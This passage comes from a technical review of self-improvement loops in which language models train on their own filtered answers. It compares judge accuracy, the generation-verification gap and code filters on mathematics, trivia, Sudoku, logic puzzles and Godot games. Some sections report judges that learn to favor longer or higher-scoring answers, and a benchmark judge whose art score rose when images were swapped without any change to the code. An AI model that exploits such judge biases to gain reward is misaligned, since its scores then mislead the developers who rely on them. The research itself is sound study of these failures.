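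Answers stayed at about 2,000 characters, while the length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate rose from 22.9% to 39.4% (35.5% in a comparison run without judge training). Self-rewarding can therefore improve chat without making answers longer. The model improved in 17 of 18 prompt categories, but only slightly in mathematics. Length barely changed, so it is unlikely to be the main reason mathematics lagged. The prompts came from the same pool Yuan and colleagues used, so the cause could still be a shortage of suitable prompts or a weak judge. The researchers did not report GSM8K or similar benchmarks, so a loss like the one in M3 could have gone unnoticed.

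They did test one skill missing from the training prompts, answering follow-up questions. The MT-Bench score for second turns fell from 7.91 to 7.75 in the initial fine-tuning on judging examples. Over the four rounds that followed, it fell further to 7.68 in the run without judge training but rose to 7.84 in the run with it. Both runs used the same prompts, so the judge seems to have affected even a skill that the loop never trained directly, although the differences are small.

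The judge's agreement with human rankings started at 62.8%, peaked at 66.6% after the second round of training and fell to 63.0% after the fourth. As a side effect of training, the meta-judge developed a strong bias toward judgments that gave higher scores. When two judgments gave different scores, it initially chose the higher one 63% of the time, and after one round of training 98% of the time. The judge's average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to distinguish good answers from mediocre ones. In a filter that accepts every answer above a fixed score, the same drift would raise the false-accept rate.

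Selecting pairs with a larger, separate reward model, Starling-RM-34B, did not fix the problem. After one round, the length-adjusted win rate was 24.6%, compared with 27.9% when the model judged itself. The researchers suspect that Starling also favors long answers.

### Using DPO's implicit reward

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, do not ask the model for a judgment at all. Their method, DICE, starts from a model that has already been through DPO and scores an answer y to a prompt x by how much that training raised its probability:

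r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

The symbols have the same meaning as in the DPO loss. In each round, DICE ranks 16 answers to a prompt by this reward and trains on the best and the worst.

The raw reward strongly favored longer answers. In the first round, preferred answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than rejected ones. Chen and colleagues subtracted a penalty proportional to length and adjusted the penalty until the average difference was close to zero. The table shows the effect of one round on Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, without any other changes to the training data.

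| Length penalty | Length-adjusted win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Before the round | 12.69% | – |
| None | 13.32% | 2,570 |
| Balanced | 18.88% | 2,109 |
| Twice the balanced value | 14.40% | 876 |

With the same starting model and prompts, correcting one bias in the filter raised the gain from 0.6 points to 6.2, but overcorrecting removed most of the benefit. This is much more direct evidence that the filter selected the wrong examples than anything in the original experiment, although it concerns chat quality rather than a loss in another subject.

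To limit forgetting, Chen and colleagues also mixed in pairs from the preference data used for the model's first DPO training. Zephyr scored 20.71% when half the pairs were old and 18.88% without old pairs. The old pairs probably also had more accurate labels, so better selection may have contributed as much to the improvement as reduced forgetting. A model based on Llama 3 did best when old pairs made up only a tenth of the mix, and they raised its score by only 0.6 points.

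Neither correction kept the loop improving. In a third round, the length-adjusted win rate fell from 20.71% to 14.02% for Zephyr and from 27.55% to 20.61% for the Llama 3 model. Chen and colleagues suspect that reusing the same prompts in every round caused the drop. Their experiments, like the Meta-Rewarding ones, measured only chat.

Errors in the labels could also accumulate. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, note that a self-rewarding model must name a winner even when two answers are about equally good. The next model then learns from an arbitrary choice and judges with whatever bias it has picked up. CREAM ranks the answers with both the current model and the previous one, and measures how consistent the two rankings are. If C is that consistency, between 0 and 1, the training loss becomes

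C × (loss for the pair as ranked) + (1 − C) × (loss for the pair reversed)

At C = 0.5 the two terms balance, and the model learns no preference from the pair. The method reduces the influence of unstable judgments, but it cannot detect a bias that both models share, such as a consistent preference for longer responses.

### The same loop on mathematics

If missing prompts caused the weak results in mathematics, a loop with mathematics prompts should do better. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran such a loop on two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math, an open model specialized in mathematics. One version used the original method, in which the model scores whole solutions out of five. In the other, the model compared possible next steps in pairs, and DPO trained it to prefer the best step over the worst. The table gives average accuracy (%) on six mathematics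 benchmarks before the first round and after the third.

| Model and judging method | Before | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, whole solutions | 51.9 | 53.1 |
| 7B, single steps | 51.3 | 55.7 |
| 72B, whole solutions | 57.1 | 55.8 |
| 72B, single steps | 55.9 | 60.6 |

The drop for the 72B model is weaker evidence of a regression than it looks, because it comes entirely from three problems on two of the six benchmarks, both small competitions. The model solved one fewer problem out of 30 on the first and two fewer out of 40 on the second. Its average on the other four benchmarks rose by about 0.2 points. Judging whole solutions therefore stalled the model's improvement more than it lowered its performance, while judging single steps raised the average on those four benchmarks by 1.3 points.

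Suitable prompts were still not enough. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the accuracy of the judgments. In a separate check, GPT-4o's judgments matched people's 88% of the time when it compared single steps, but only 32% when it scored whole solutions. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since matching an exact score is harder than picking the better of two steps. The stepwise version also began with different judging data, prepared using a reward model and OpenAI's o1, and trained on individual steps instead of complete answers. A better filter probably contributed to its success, but the experiment does not separate the filter's effect from those of the other changes.

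### Confidence without correctness

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer a mathematical account of these loops. They replace the judge with a simple assumption, that the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability the model already gives it:

rₜ(y|x) = log πₜ(y|x)

Training then maximizes this reward while keeping the new model close to the old one. With unlimited data, the solution is

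πₜ₊₁(y|x) ∝ πₜ(y|x)ᵏ

for some k greater than 1, so likely answers become likelier and unlikely ones rarer. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.6 and the right one with probability 0.4. If k is 2, the probability of the wrong answer rises to 0.69 after one round, 0.84 after two and 0.96 after three. If the right answer had started at 0.6, it would have gained in the same way.

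The main theorem deals with limited data. Let y* be the answer the final model considers most probable. After T rounds with n pairs of answers each, the share of prompts on which y* has a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most of the order of

[1 / (γδ√n)] × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

κ₀ is the average of 1/p, where p is the probability the starting model gives its most likely answer, so κ₀ is large when those probabilities are low. The constant c is the lowest probability that any model in the sequence gives its most likely answer, and γ measures the smallest lead of a most likely answer over the runner-up. The term with κ₀ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, so a model that starts with low probabilities for its most likely answers can still end up with high ones.

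The theorem guarantees that the model will narrow, concentrating on one answer y* per prompt, but does not require y* to be correct. Fu and colleagues write that the early rounds "are not aimed at fitting an external true preference". Accuracy would rise in subjects where those answers are mostly right and fall where they are mostly wrong. The theory also assumes that all answers have the same length, so it cannot reproduce the length bias that mattered so much in DICE. It explains how a loop can become stable, but not why M3 was better at chat and worse at GSM8K.

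An experiment with a similar reward shows that a model can get better at judging solutions while getting worse at producing them. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) tested CRew-DPO, which turns the model's own confidence into preference pairs, on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 71.2% to 75.0% in the first round and fell to 71.4% in the second. The model's score on RewardMATH, which tests how well it evaluates solutions, rose in both rounds, from 27.1% to 36.0% and then 38.7%. In a comparison run with the usual judging prompt, the RewardMATH score stayed at 27.1%, while MATH-500 accuracy rose from 71.2% to 74.0% and then fell to 72.4%. On the easier GSM8K problems, neither method lost accuracy in the second round.

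## Which tasks a model can judge for itself

A change in accuracy after a round of self-training reflects both the model's judging and the training. Song and colleagues separated the two by measuring how much a model's own judgments improved a set of answers before any training. Most models could pick out their better answers to mathematics problems, but none could for trivia questions, and only a few of the largest could for small Sudoku puzzles.

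### The generation-verification gap

Song and colleagues define the generation-verification gap, the rise in accuracy from filtering alone, for any method of scoring. A judge gives each answer y to a prompt x a weight w(x, y). Filtering changes the probability of that answer from π(y|x) to

π(y|x) w(x, y) / Σ π(y′|x) w(x, y′)

where the sum runs over every answer y′ the generator could give. Rejection sampling uses a weight of 1 for accepted answers and 0 for the rest. For a single prompt, the gap is then the filter's precision minus the generator's accuracy. If p is that accuracy, t the filter's recall and f its false-accept rate, the precision formula gives

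gap = p(1 − p)(t − f) / (pt + (1 − p)f)

In domain A of the earlier example (p = 0.3, t = 0.9, f = 0.2), the gap is 0.36. In domain C, where f is larger than t, it is −0.07.

Song and colleagues calculate the gap for each prompt and then take the average. Pooling the answers from all prompts first can make a useless filter look good. Suppose a generator is right 90% of the time on an easy prompt and 10% of the time on a hard one, and a filter accepts every answer to the easy prompt and a random tenth of the answers to the hard one. When the answers are pooled, 83% of the accepted ones are correct, compared with 50% of all those generated. But the filter doesn't raise accuracy on either prompt, so the average gap is zero.

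A generator that is right 99% of the time cannot have a gap above 0.01, no matter how good the judge is. The relative gap corrects for this by dividing each prompt's gap by the error rate, 1 − p, before averaging. For a single prompt, the relative gap is the share of errors that filtering removes. In domain A, this share is 0.36 / 0.70, or 51%.

A round raises accuracy by at least the gap minus whatever the model fails to learn from the filtered answers. In domain A, accuracy would still reach at least 0.61 if that shortfall were 0.05. This guarantee covers only the task on which the developers measured the gap, so the model could still forget other skills.

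### Mathematics, trivia and Sudoku

Song and colleagues tested more than 20 models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used base models, which have had no chat training, because some chat models have already been through a form of self-improvement. Each model wrote 128 answers to every prompt and judged each answer once.

The study compared three ways for a model to judge answers. In a one-word verdict, the model labels an answer "Correct" or "Incorrect", and the probability it assigns to "Correct" is the score. In a written judgment, it gives a short justification and then a verdict or a grade from 1 to 10. In a tournament, it compares answers in pairs, and the winners advance to the next round.

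The table shows Qwen-2's results on GSM8K, on the trivia benchmark Natural Questions, and on 288 Sudoku puzzles with a 4-by-4 grid. Accuracy is in percent and gaps are in percentage points.

| Task and measure | 0.5B | 1.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, accuracy | 26.2 | 48.8 | 76.4 | 81.7 |
| GSM8K, gap with one-word verdicts | +3.4 | +5.3 | +4.7 | +2.4 |
| GSM8K, gap with written grades | +0.6 | +2.8 | +2.0 | +2.1 |
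| Natural Questions, accuracy | 6.5 | 13.9 | 29.1 | 41.5 |
| Natural Questions, gap with one-word verdicts | −0.1 | 0.0 | +0.8 | +0.3 |
| Sudoku, accuracy | 0.7 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 8.8 |
| Sudoku, gap with written judgments | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 | +17.0 |

Song and colleagues conclude that small models cannot improve themselves on GSM8K. The smallest Qwen-1.5 model fits that conclusion, with gaps between −3.7 and +0.4 points. Two of their other examples, Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B, fit it less well. Their gaps were less than one point with written judgments but 3.4 and 2.2 points with one-word verdicts. The smallest models may be unable to write a useful critique even when their word probabilities contain some information about correctness.

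One-word verdicts were also less reliable. For Qwen-1.5 14B, they produced a gap of −5.6 points, while written verdicts on the same task produced a gap of +1.8. A filter can therefore help or harm depending on how developers ask for the judgment.

With written grades, the relative gap on GSM8K generally grew with pretraining compute, from −0.1% for the smallest Qwen-1.5 model to 15.0% for the largest, though the 7B model's gap was smaller than the 4B model's. The absolute gap showed no such trend, partly because larger models had fewer errors left to remove.

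On Natural Questions, every model had a gap of less than one point. Song and colleagues argue that checking a trivia answer takes the same knowledge as producing it. A model that has learned the wrong birthplace for a composer will probably approve that birthplace when judging.

Most models could not reliably check a finished 4-by-4 Sudoku grid, even though checking one should be easier than solving it. Checking only requires confirming that each of the four rows, four columns and four blocks contains the numbers 1 to 4, while solving can require a search. After seeing this result, Song and colleagues suggested that models see many worked checks of mathematics in pretraining but few of Sudoku.

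Qwen-2 72B could tell correct grids from wrong ones. Filtering raised its accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8%, so if the puzzles were equally hard, it accepted correct grids about 3.6 times as often as wrong ones. Size alone was not enough, however. Llama-3.1 70B gained 5.5 points, but Llama-3 70B lost 0.8, and Llama-2 70B filtered out nearly all of its few correct solutions.

The two failures need different remedies. A short program could check every Sudoku grid perfectly, and a more capable model can learn to do the same. For trivia, more careful reasoning helps little if the model lacks the fact, so the filter needs an outside source.

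Song and colleagues used only one-word verdicts on Natural Questions, so a better method of judging might have found a gap. Lu and colleagues tested this indirectly, using judges that reasoned in writing before giving a verdict, and also found larger gains on mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than on questions about science, social science and common sense. Gains were also smaller on matrix multiplication, which is mathematical but offers no obvious shortcut for checking the result. Gains seem to depend on whether checking is easier than solving, not on whether the task involves mathematics.

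### Facts a model can recognize but not recall

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found that models can sometimes confirm facts they cannot state. The researchers invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each. Every model learned to confirm a fact before it could state it. When training continued on unrelated facts, the models' ability to state the original ones collapsed, while their ability to confirm them declined more slowly.

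A further experiment tested commercial models for the same pattern, using stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For topics and years with little coverage, models could neither state nor check the facts. With more coverage they could check facts but not state them, and with the most coverage they could do both. This suggests that the gap between checking and stating exists mainly for facts a model has seen a moderate number of times.

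OpenAI's GPT 5.4 gave the correct answer 50% of the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. When it judged scores, it accepted 80% of correct ones (t = 0.80) and 12% of wrong ones (f = 0.12). If those rates held for its own answers, filtering would raise the accuracy of the answers it kept from 50% to 87%.

Davidson and colleagues' results probably would not hold in a self-training loop, which has to reject mistakes the model itself found likely. Their wrong scores were altered versions of the correct ones. Their test on the weekly Billboard song chart shows that the choice of wrong answer matters. GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 rejected a randomly chosen top-ten song more often than one that had held the same position a few weeks earlier or later. Song and colleagues measured the near-zero gap in Natural Questions on the models' own answers, so it is better evidence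 about self-training, although it comes from older models.

A model may also fail to reject outdated facts. When Davidson and colleagues retrained their models with a new answer to a question, the models began giving the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct. A loop that used such a model as its filter could not remove outdated answers, though Davidson and colleagues did not run one.

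### Judging another model's answers

Song and colleagues had models of different sizes within the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families judge one another, to separate the judge's ability from the generator's. With the other model held fixed, the gap grew with the judge's size and shrank with the generator's, because larger generators made errors that were harder to detect. When a small judge was paired with a larger generator, the gap was not always positive.

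These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and the advantage of size has since become less clear. Lu and colleagues compared 37 models and found that newer reasoning models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, gained almost nothing from judging their own answers. Their judgments improved other models' answers much more, especially when the other model came from a different family.

One explanation is that reasoning models already check their work while answering, which leaves fewer detectable errors for a second pass to remove. Lu and colleagues searched the answers for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. This evidence is a correlation, and the phrases do not prove that a model made a useful check.

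The more a generator's solutions resembled the judge's own, the more often the judge also accepted wrong ones. Lu and colleagues examined two Qwen families before and after reasoning training. The training made models accept their own wrong answers more often, although it made them better judges of other families' answers. Benchmark accuracy is therefore not enough for choosing a judge, because the same judge can be much less useful for one generator than for another.

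### Why the gap disappears

Song and colleagues repeated the loop on GSM8K with four Qwen-1.5 models, from 7B to 72B. With written verdicts, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for every size. On MATH, this took four rounds. When the 7B model gave one-word verdicts instead, the gap closed after a single round.

The gap can close while many answers are still wrong. In the formula for a single prompt, the factor p(1 − p) is zero when the generator is always right or always wrong. A model that always answers the same 70% of prompts correctly and always gets the other 30% wrong therefore has a gap of zero, because no prompt has both good and bad answers to choose from. One-word verdicts pushed accuracy on individual prompts toward these extremes, while written judgments raised accuracy slightly on most prompts, which is consistent with the difference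 in how quickly the gap closed.

After the first round, the 7B and 14B models scored higher than the filtered answers they had learned from. Song and colleagues compared a strict scorer, which looked for the answer in the required format, with a more flexible one. The difference between the two scorers' results disappeared after that round, so the extra improvement came from following the format.

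The rounds also raised the 7B model's pass@k, the share of problems it solves within k attempts, for small k but lowered it for large k. To find the cause, Song and colleagues reran the loop with two other filters. Pass@k fell when Qwen-1.5 72B was the judge but not when the filter used the answer key. In this experiment, then, the loss came from the model settling on incorrect answers that the judge accepted. An accurate filter does not always prevent such a loss, since pass@64 also fell in Strozzi's loop with an exact checker.

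Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, use a related gap to model the whole training curve. They let Uₛ be the model's average uncertainty about an answer it samples, measured as the negative log-probability of that answer. Uᵥ is the same quantity for an answer the model selects from several candidates. The model first discards candidates to which it gives low grades, then picks the one it considers most probable, adjusted for length. The gap is G = Uₛ − Uᵥ, and the two quantities change during training according to

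dUₛ/dt = −α(kG − b)

dUᵥ/dt = −β(kG − b)

where α is greater than β, so the sampled answers catch up with the selected ones. The constants k and b describe how strongly the gap drives learning. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the gap decays exponentially toward b/k, which need not be zero. If G₀ is the gap at the start, the model's uncertainty eventually falls by a total of

[α / (α − β)] × (G₀ − b/k)

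For example, if α is three times β and the gap closes by 0.2, Uₛ falls by 0.3. The larger the initial gap, the more the loop can achieve before it stalls. Over ten passes through the data, exponential curves fitted the measurements well, with an R² above 0.9 for Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model.

Like the theory of Fu and colleagues, this theory describes confidence, not correctness. Accuracy did rise in these experiments, at least on the training questions. Phi-4-mini went from 30.3% to 45.1% on MATH and from 73.4% to 88.5% on GSM8K. Llama-3.2-3B went from 36.0% to 49.2% on MATH and from 63.1% to 88.7% on GSM8K.

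Sun and colleagues also replaced some of the self-selected answers with answers from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3. On average, this raised MATH scores by 1.2 points for Phi-4-mini and 3.4 for Llama, but barely changed their GSM8K scores (+0.1 and −0.8). DeepSeek-V3's own accuracy on GSM8K was 91.2%, little better than the models reached alone. Whether the outside answers came early, late or evenly throughout training changed the final accuracy by at most 2.2 points.

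### Requiring unlike filters to agree

Combining filters that make different mistakes can work better than using any one of them alone. Suppose two filters each accept 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, and make their errors independently. Requiring both to accept an answer keeps 81% of the correct answers and 4% of the wrong ones. If 30% of the generator's answers are correct, the share of accepted answers that are correct rises from 66% with one filter to 90% with both. The second filter doesn't help if it makes exactly the same errors as the first.

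Song and colleagues found low correlations between one-word and written judgments, even when the same model made both. They then kept only the answers that passed every filter. The table shows the resulting gaps, in percentage points, for Qwen-2 on GSM8K.

| Filter | 1.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-word verdict | 5.27 | 4.66 | 2.38 |
| Written verdict | 1.26 | 2.36 | 2.51 |
| Written grade | 2.78 | 1.97 | 2.08 |
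| All three | 7.61 | 5.46 | 3.65 |

Adding a harmful filter can make a combination of filters worse. For Qwen-1.5 14B, the two written methods together gave a gap of 2.5 points. Adding the one-word verdict, which had a negative gap when used alone, lowered the gap to −5.6 points. Developers therefore need to check each filter separately before combining them.

With many judges, requiring all of them to agree would reject too many correct answers. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) instead combined the scores of up to 33 judges and reward models to choose one answer from many. The judges' success rates differed by as much as 37.5 points. A weighted combination that used correct labels to favor better judges beat a plain average by up to 11.2 points.

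Their method, Weaver, estimates the weights with very few labels by looking at how often the judges agree. Suppose judges 1 and 2 have recalls t₁ and t₂ and false-accept rates f₁ and f₂. If their errors are independent, the share of answers that both accept is

p t₁t₂ + (1 − p) f₁f₂

Judge 1 alone accepts a share p t₁ + (1 − p) f₁. The researchers can observe all these acceptance rates and estimate p from a labeled sample of about 1% of the questions. Three or more judges give enough equations to estimate every t and f. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that, for models with 70 billion parameters, choosing answers this way gave a 14.5% improvement over taking the first answer. They tested selection at the time of use and did not train the generator on the chosen answers.

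The independence assumption is also the method's main weakness. If several judges approve the same wrong answers, their agreement looks like evidence of accuracy. (Saad-Falcon and colleagues also use the term "generation-verification gap" differently, for pass@k minus the accuracy of the selected answers. In their sense, a smaller gap means a better filter.)

### Self-judging compared with an oracle

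A positive gap shows that filtering helps, but not how much more a better filter would help. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) measured this at Google in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* by running the same loop with self-judging and with an oracle. They used Knights and Knaves, logic puzzles in which each person either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver has to work out which from their statements. Each puzzle has one solution, and adding people makes it harder.

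The model wrote eight answers to each puzzle and judged each answer 16 times. In the standard setting, an answer counted as correct if at least 60% of the verdicts were positive and as wrong if at least 60% were negative. Qi and colleagues discarded the rest and used DPO to train on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. In the oracle runs, the labels came from the known solutions. Training in the single-round runs used only puzzles with two or three people, while all tests covered puzzles with two to eight. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

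| Model and training | Before | Self-judged | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, one round | 7.8 | 8.4 | 12.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B, one round | 31.0 | 40.7 | 46.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B, easy puzzles then harder ones | 31.0 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B, one round | 47.5 | 51.1 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, one round | 17.3 | 19.4 | 30.6 |

Self-judging gave the 4B model about 62% of the oracle's improvement in both one-round and two-stage training, but gave Qwen2.5-7B only 16%. The Gemma figures slightly overstate the benefit of self-judging because they show the best of four thresholds for accepting an answer. For the 1B model, the other three thresholds lowered accuracy to between 5.6% and 6.5%. Using the same prompts, the oracle raised accuracy to 12.5%, so the filter rather than forgetting caused those losses.

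The smallest model gained so little because its judge could barely tell correct answers from wrong ones. In a check of 50 correct and 50 wrong answers, it accepted 16 of the correct ones and 15 of the wrong ones. The 4B judge at first accepted 26 correct answers and 21 wrong ones, but after one round of training it accepted 31 and 9. Training on its own judgments had made it a better judge, at least on this small sample.

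Letting the model revise its answers narrowed the difference further. Qi and colleagues had the judge explain what was wrong, asked the generator to correct it, and trained on pairs in which a rejected answer became an accepted one. The 12B model reached 52.8%, close to the 53.6% it achieved with an oracle and no revision, but the 1B model stayed at its original 7.8%. In 100 trials with the 4B model, one revision fixed 27 wrong answers but made 12 correct ones wrong.

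The oracle helped more in the second round of training than in the first. Self-judging followed by an oracle round reached 53.3%, the same as using the oracle in both rounds. When the oracle round came first, the model reached at most 48.0%, only 1.4 points above its score after the oracle round alone. Errors in the first round apparently did no lasting harm on these puzzles.

Three self-judged rounds on the easy puzzles raised the 4B model's pass@1 from 31.0% to 44.1%, but pass@32 rose only from 78.0% to 78.8%. The model gave correct answers more often but could solve hardly any additional puzzles. Unlike the 7B model that Song and colleagues trained, it did not lose coverage, though a loss might appear only with more than 32 attempts.

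Qi and colleagues also trained the 4B model on a broader set of reasoning prompts, including proofs and science questions. Its score rose from 75.8% to 77.4% on MATH-500 and from 84.5% to 87.4% on word problems with tables, but fell from 89.2% to 89.0% on GSM8K. They suspect the judge could not recognize plausible but flawed solutions to open-ended questions. Many of those prompts have no answer that a program can check, so the researchers could not run the oracle comparison that would distinguish bad judging from a mismatch between the training prompts and the tests.

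## Changing only the precision of a code filter

Qi and colleagues replaced a model's own judgments with an oracle, which changes a filter's precision and recall together. Zhou and colleagues separated the two in experiments on code by keeping the model, training method and amount of data the same and changing only which programs the filter let through.

### Games that must launch

The first experiment used the 140 tasks in *GameCraft-Bench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which span 15 families such as platformers and puzzles. In each task, the model reads a one-paragraph brief and writes a complete project for the Godot game engine, including a configuration file, scenes and scripts. One broken part can stop the whole game from running.

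Zhou and colleagues' filter starts each project in Godot and accepts it only if the engine exits normally and reports no errors in reading scripts or loading files. They did not use the benchmark's own judge, a model that looks at the running game and scores it, because it was too easy to fool. Replacing colored placeholder shapes with real images raised the judge's art score by 80% without changing the code, and randomly chosen images also raised it.

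Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on 111 reference projects from ten families. The fine-tuned model then wrote eight projects for each of the 111 briefs, 888 in all, of which 73 launched cleanly. After removing duplicates, very small projects and any beyond two per brief, they added the remaining 67 to the reference projects and trained the original Qwen3-14B on the combined set. The table shows results on 25 tasks from four families that the model never trained on.

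| Round | Self-written projects in training | Projects that launch | Tasks with a launch in 32 attempts | Projects that launch and follow the brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 8.8% | 84% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 67 | 13.6% | 88% | 7.4% |
| 2 | 123 | 30.9% | 100% | 12.4% |
| 3 | 186 | 42.2% | 100% | 14.4% |

After three rounds, the launch rate was higher on all 25 tasks. In three repeats with different random seeds, it rose similarly, to an average of 43.7%.

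The last column comes from a separate judge model that read the brief and the code and was not used in training. The share of projects that launched grew almost fivefold, while the share that also followed the brief grew almost threefold. Among projects that launched, the share that followed the brief fell from about 57% to 34%. Games improved overall, but judging them by launch rate alone overstates the improvement.

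Unlike Strozzi's loop, this one did not reduce the number of tasks the model could solve within 32 attempts. It did not clearly add new abilities either. The starting model had failed all 32 attempts at four tasks, but when Zhou and colleagues gave it 512 more attempts per task, it succeeded between 3 and 23 times on each. On those tasks, one attempt by the trained model was equivalent to 25 to 35 attempts by the starting model.

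### A filter that accepts almost everything

Zhou and colleagues then repeated the first round with a weaker filter, a build check that opens the project in Godot and quits. It accepted 887 of the 888 projects, because Godot can exit normally even when it cannot read a script or find a file. Some accepted projects called functions that did not exist, so their scripts never loaded. Others had configuration files so badly written that Godot opened its project menu instead of the game.

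The build check accepts every project that launches cleanly (100% recall) and 99.9% of those that don't, so it filters out almost nothing. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on 67 of the projects it accepted, to match the amount of data used with the strict filter. Of those 67, 54 were broken. Training with the strict filter had raised the share of projects that launched cleanly from 8.8% to 13.6%, but the model trained with the build check reached only 8.6%, so changing the filter removed the whole gain.

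The broken projects seem to have cancelled the benefit of the working ones. When Zhou and colleagues cut the strict filter's set from 67 projects to eight, the model still reached 11.3%. The build check's set produced no gain, even though it contained 13 working projects alongside 54 broken ones.

But the only regression in this experiment came from correct data. Zhou and colleagues added 67 exact copies of reference projects in place of the self-written ones, and the launch rate fell from 8.8% to 5.6%. The reference projects were all correct, so filter errors cannot explain the loss. Overfitting is a more likely cause, because training already went through the data eight times and the copies at least doubled the weight of 48 of the 111 tasks.

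Projects that pass the filter can still differ in how useful they are for training. With 67 strictly filtered projects from a later, better generator, the model reached 22.4% instead of 13.6%. Each round therefore benefits from the previous one even if the filter and the number of accepted projects stay the same.

### Programs with a known share of errors

The second experiment measured how much each increase in precision helps. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on 300 reference solutions to introductory problems from APPS, the programming dataset that Singh and colleagues also used. The model then wrote eight programs for each of 1,500 other problems. From these programs, they built three training sets of 1,300 programs each and tested the resulting models on 470 held-out problems.

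| Programs in the training set | pass@1 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the round | 20.4% | 41.5% |
| Pass every test | 25.5% | 44.8% |
| Pass at least half the tests, but not all | 22.5% | 41.0% |
| Have valid syntax, but fail at least one test | 20.3% | 38.3% |

Every program in the last two sets failed a test, so by that standard both sets have a precision of zero. Yet training on programs that passed at least half the tests raised pass@1 by 2.1 points. Training on nearly correct programs can still improve a model, and precision does not measure how wrong the accepted programs are. The last row shows the loss mentioned earlier, which appears in pass@8 but not in pass@1.

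To vary only precision, Zhou and colleagues started with 1,300 programs that passed every test and replaced a chosen share with failing programs for the same problems, keeping the mix of problems and the number of programs the same. The table gives the average gain in pass@1, in percentage points, over 23 training runs.

| Precision | Measured gain | Gain predicted by the linear rule |
|---|---|---|
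| 1.0 | 7.39 | 7.39 |
| 0.875 | 6.32 | 6.47 |
| 0.75 | 5.37 | 5.54 |
| 0.5 | 3.59 | 3.69 |
| 0.25 | 1.89 | 1.85 |

The rule is

gain at precision P ≈ P × (gain at precision 1)

and none of the measured gains differs from it by more than chance would allow. Half-correct data are worth half as much as fully correct data, and there is no threshold below which the benefit suddenly disappears.

Precision mattered much less in this training experiment than it does when a filter selects answers at the time of use. Ten more points of precision raised accuracy by about 0.74 points in training, compared with ten points at the time of use according to the formula of Lu and colleagues. Accuracy ranged only from about 22% to 28%, whereas it would have ranged from 25% to 100% if the model had copied its data exactly.

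The model improved even with three failing programs for every passing one, so low precision alone did not lower pass@1 on these problems. It might still do so over several rounds, or in a domain where the filter accepts one kind of error more often than others. The experiment tested only introductory programming, so it cannot show whether the training harmed other skills.

A precision of 1.0 here means only that every program passed its tests, which an incorrect program can also do. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) reports a manual check of 50 programs that had passed the APPS tests, each for a different problem, and 60% were wrong. The share was probably lower in Zhou and colleagues' data, because eight attempts per problem give a faulty program far fewer chances to pass than the 10,000 used in that check. Still, the true precision of their cleanest set was likely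 below 1.

### Wrong programs cost more than missing ones

A filter can also err by rejecting correct programs. To compare the two kinds of error, Zhou and colleagues hid three quarters of the correct programs for every problem and filled the training set from the rest. Compared with training on unrestricted correct data, pass@1 changed by −0.03 points (95% interval −0.74 to +0.63). Replacing a quarter of the training set with wrong programs lowered pass@1 by 1.58 points (95% interval for the change −2.23 to −0.95).

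Replacing correct programs with wrong ones both adds wrong programs and removes correct ones, so a further experiment, starting with 944 correct programs, separated the two effects. The table shows how each change affected pass@1, in percentage points.

| Training set | Change in pass@1 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 708 correct programs | −0.91 | −1.86 to +0.06 |
| 708 correct programs, with 236 of them repeated | +0.40 | −0.18 to +1.03 |
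| 708 correct programs and 236 wrong ones | −2.17 | −3.02 to −1.46 |

The model also trained for a quarter fewer steps on the first set. Repeating programs to make up the difference eliminated the loss, so most of the damage in the last row came from the wrong programs. Repetition did no measurable harm here, unlike with the copied game projects.

For rejection sampling, this favors a cautious filter. If a filter rejects many correct answers, developers can sample more to fill the training set, but if it accepts wrong ones, the additional data will contain the same errors. An important limit of the comparison is that Zhou and colleagues hid the same share of correct programs for every problem, whereas a real filter may reject nearly all the correct answers to some problems and so remove those problems from the training set.

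The benefit of extra sampling also depended on the filter's precision. Raising the number of programs per problem from 8 to 32 added 1.62 points when the filter required every test to pass, but made no measurable difference when it accepted programs that passed only some of the tests. The strict filter with 8 samples beat the partial one with 32, with a quarter as many programs to generate and test.

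As in mathematics, larger samples bring in problems that the model rarely solves, where passing answers are more often wrong. *Mining or Synthesis?*, which found that pattern, also gives a reason why rare solutions are hard to learn from even if the filter is perfect. Suppose a correct solution appears once in N attempts and training raises its probability to η. The model must then move away from its starting distribution by at least roughly

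η log N − H(η)

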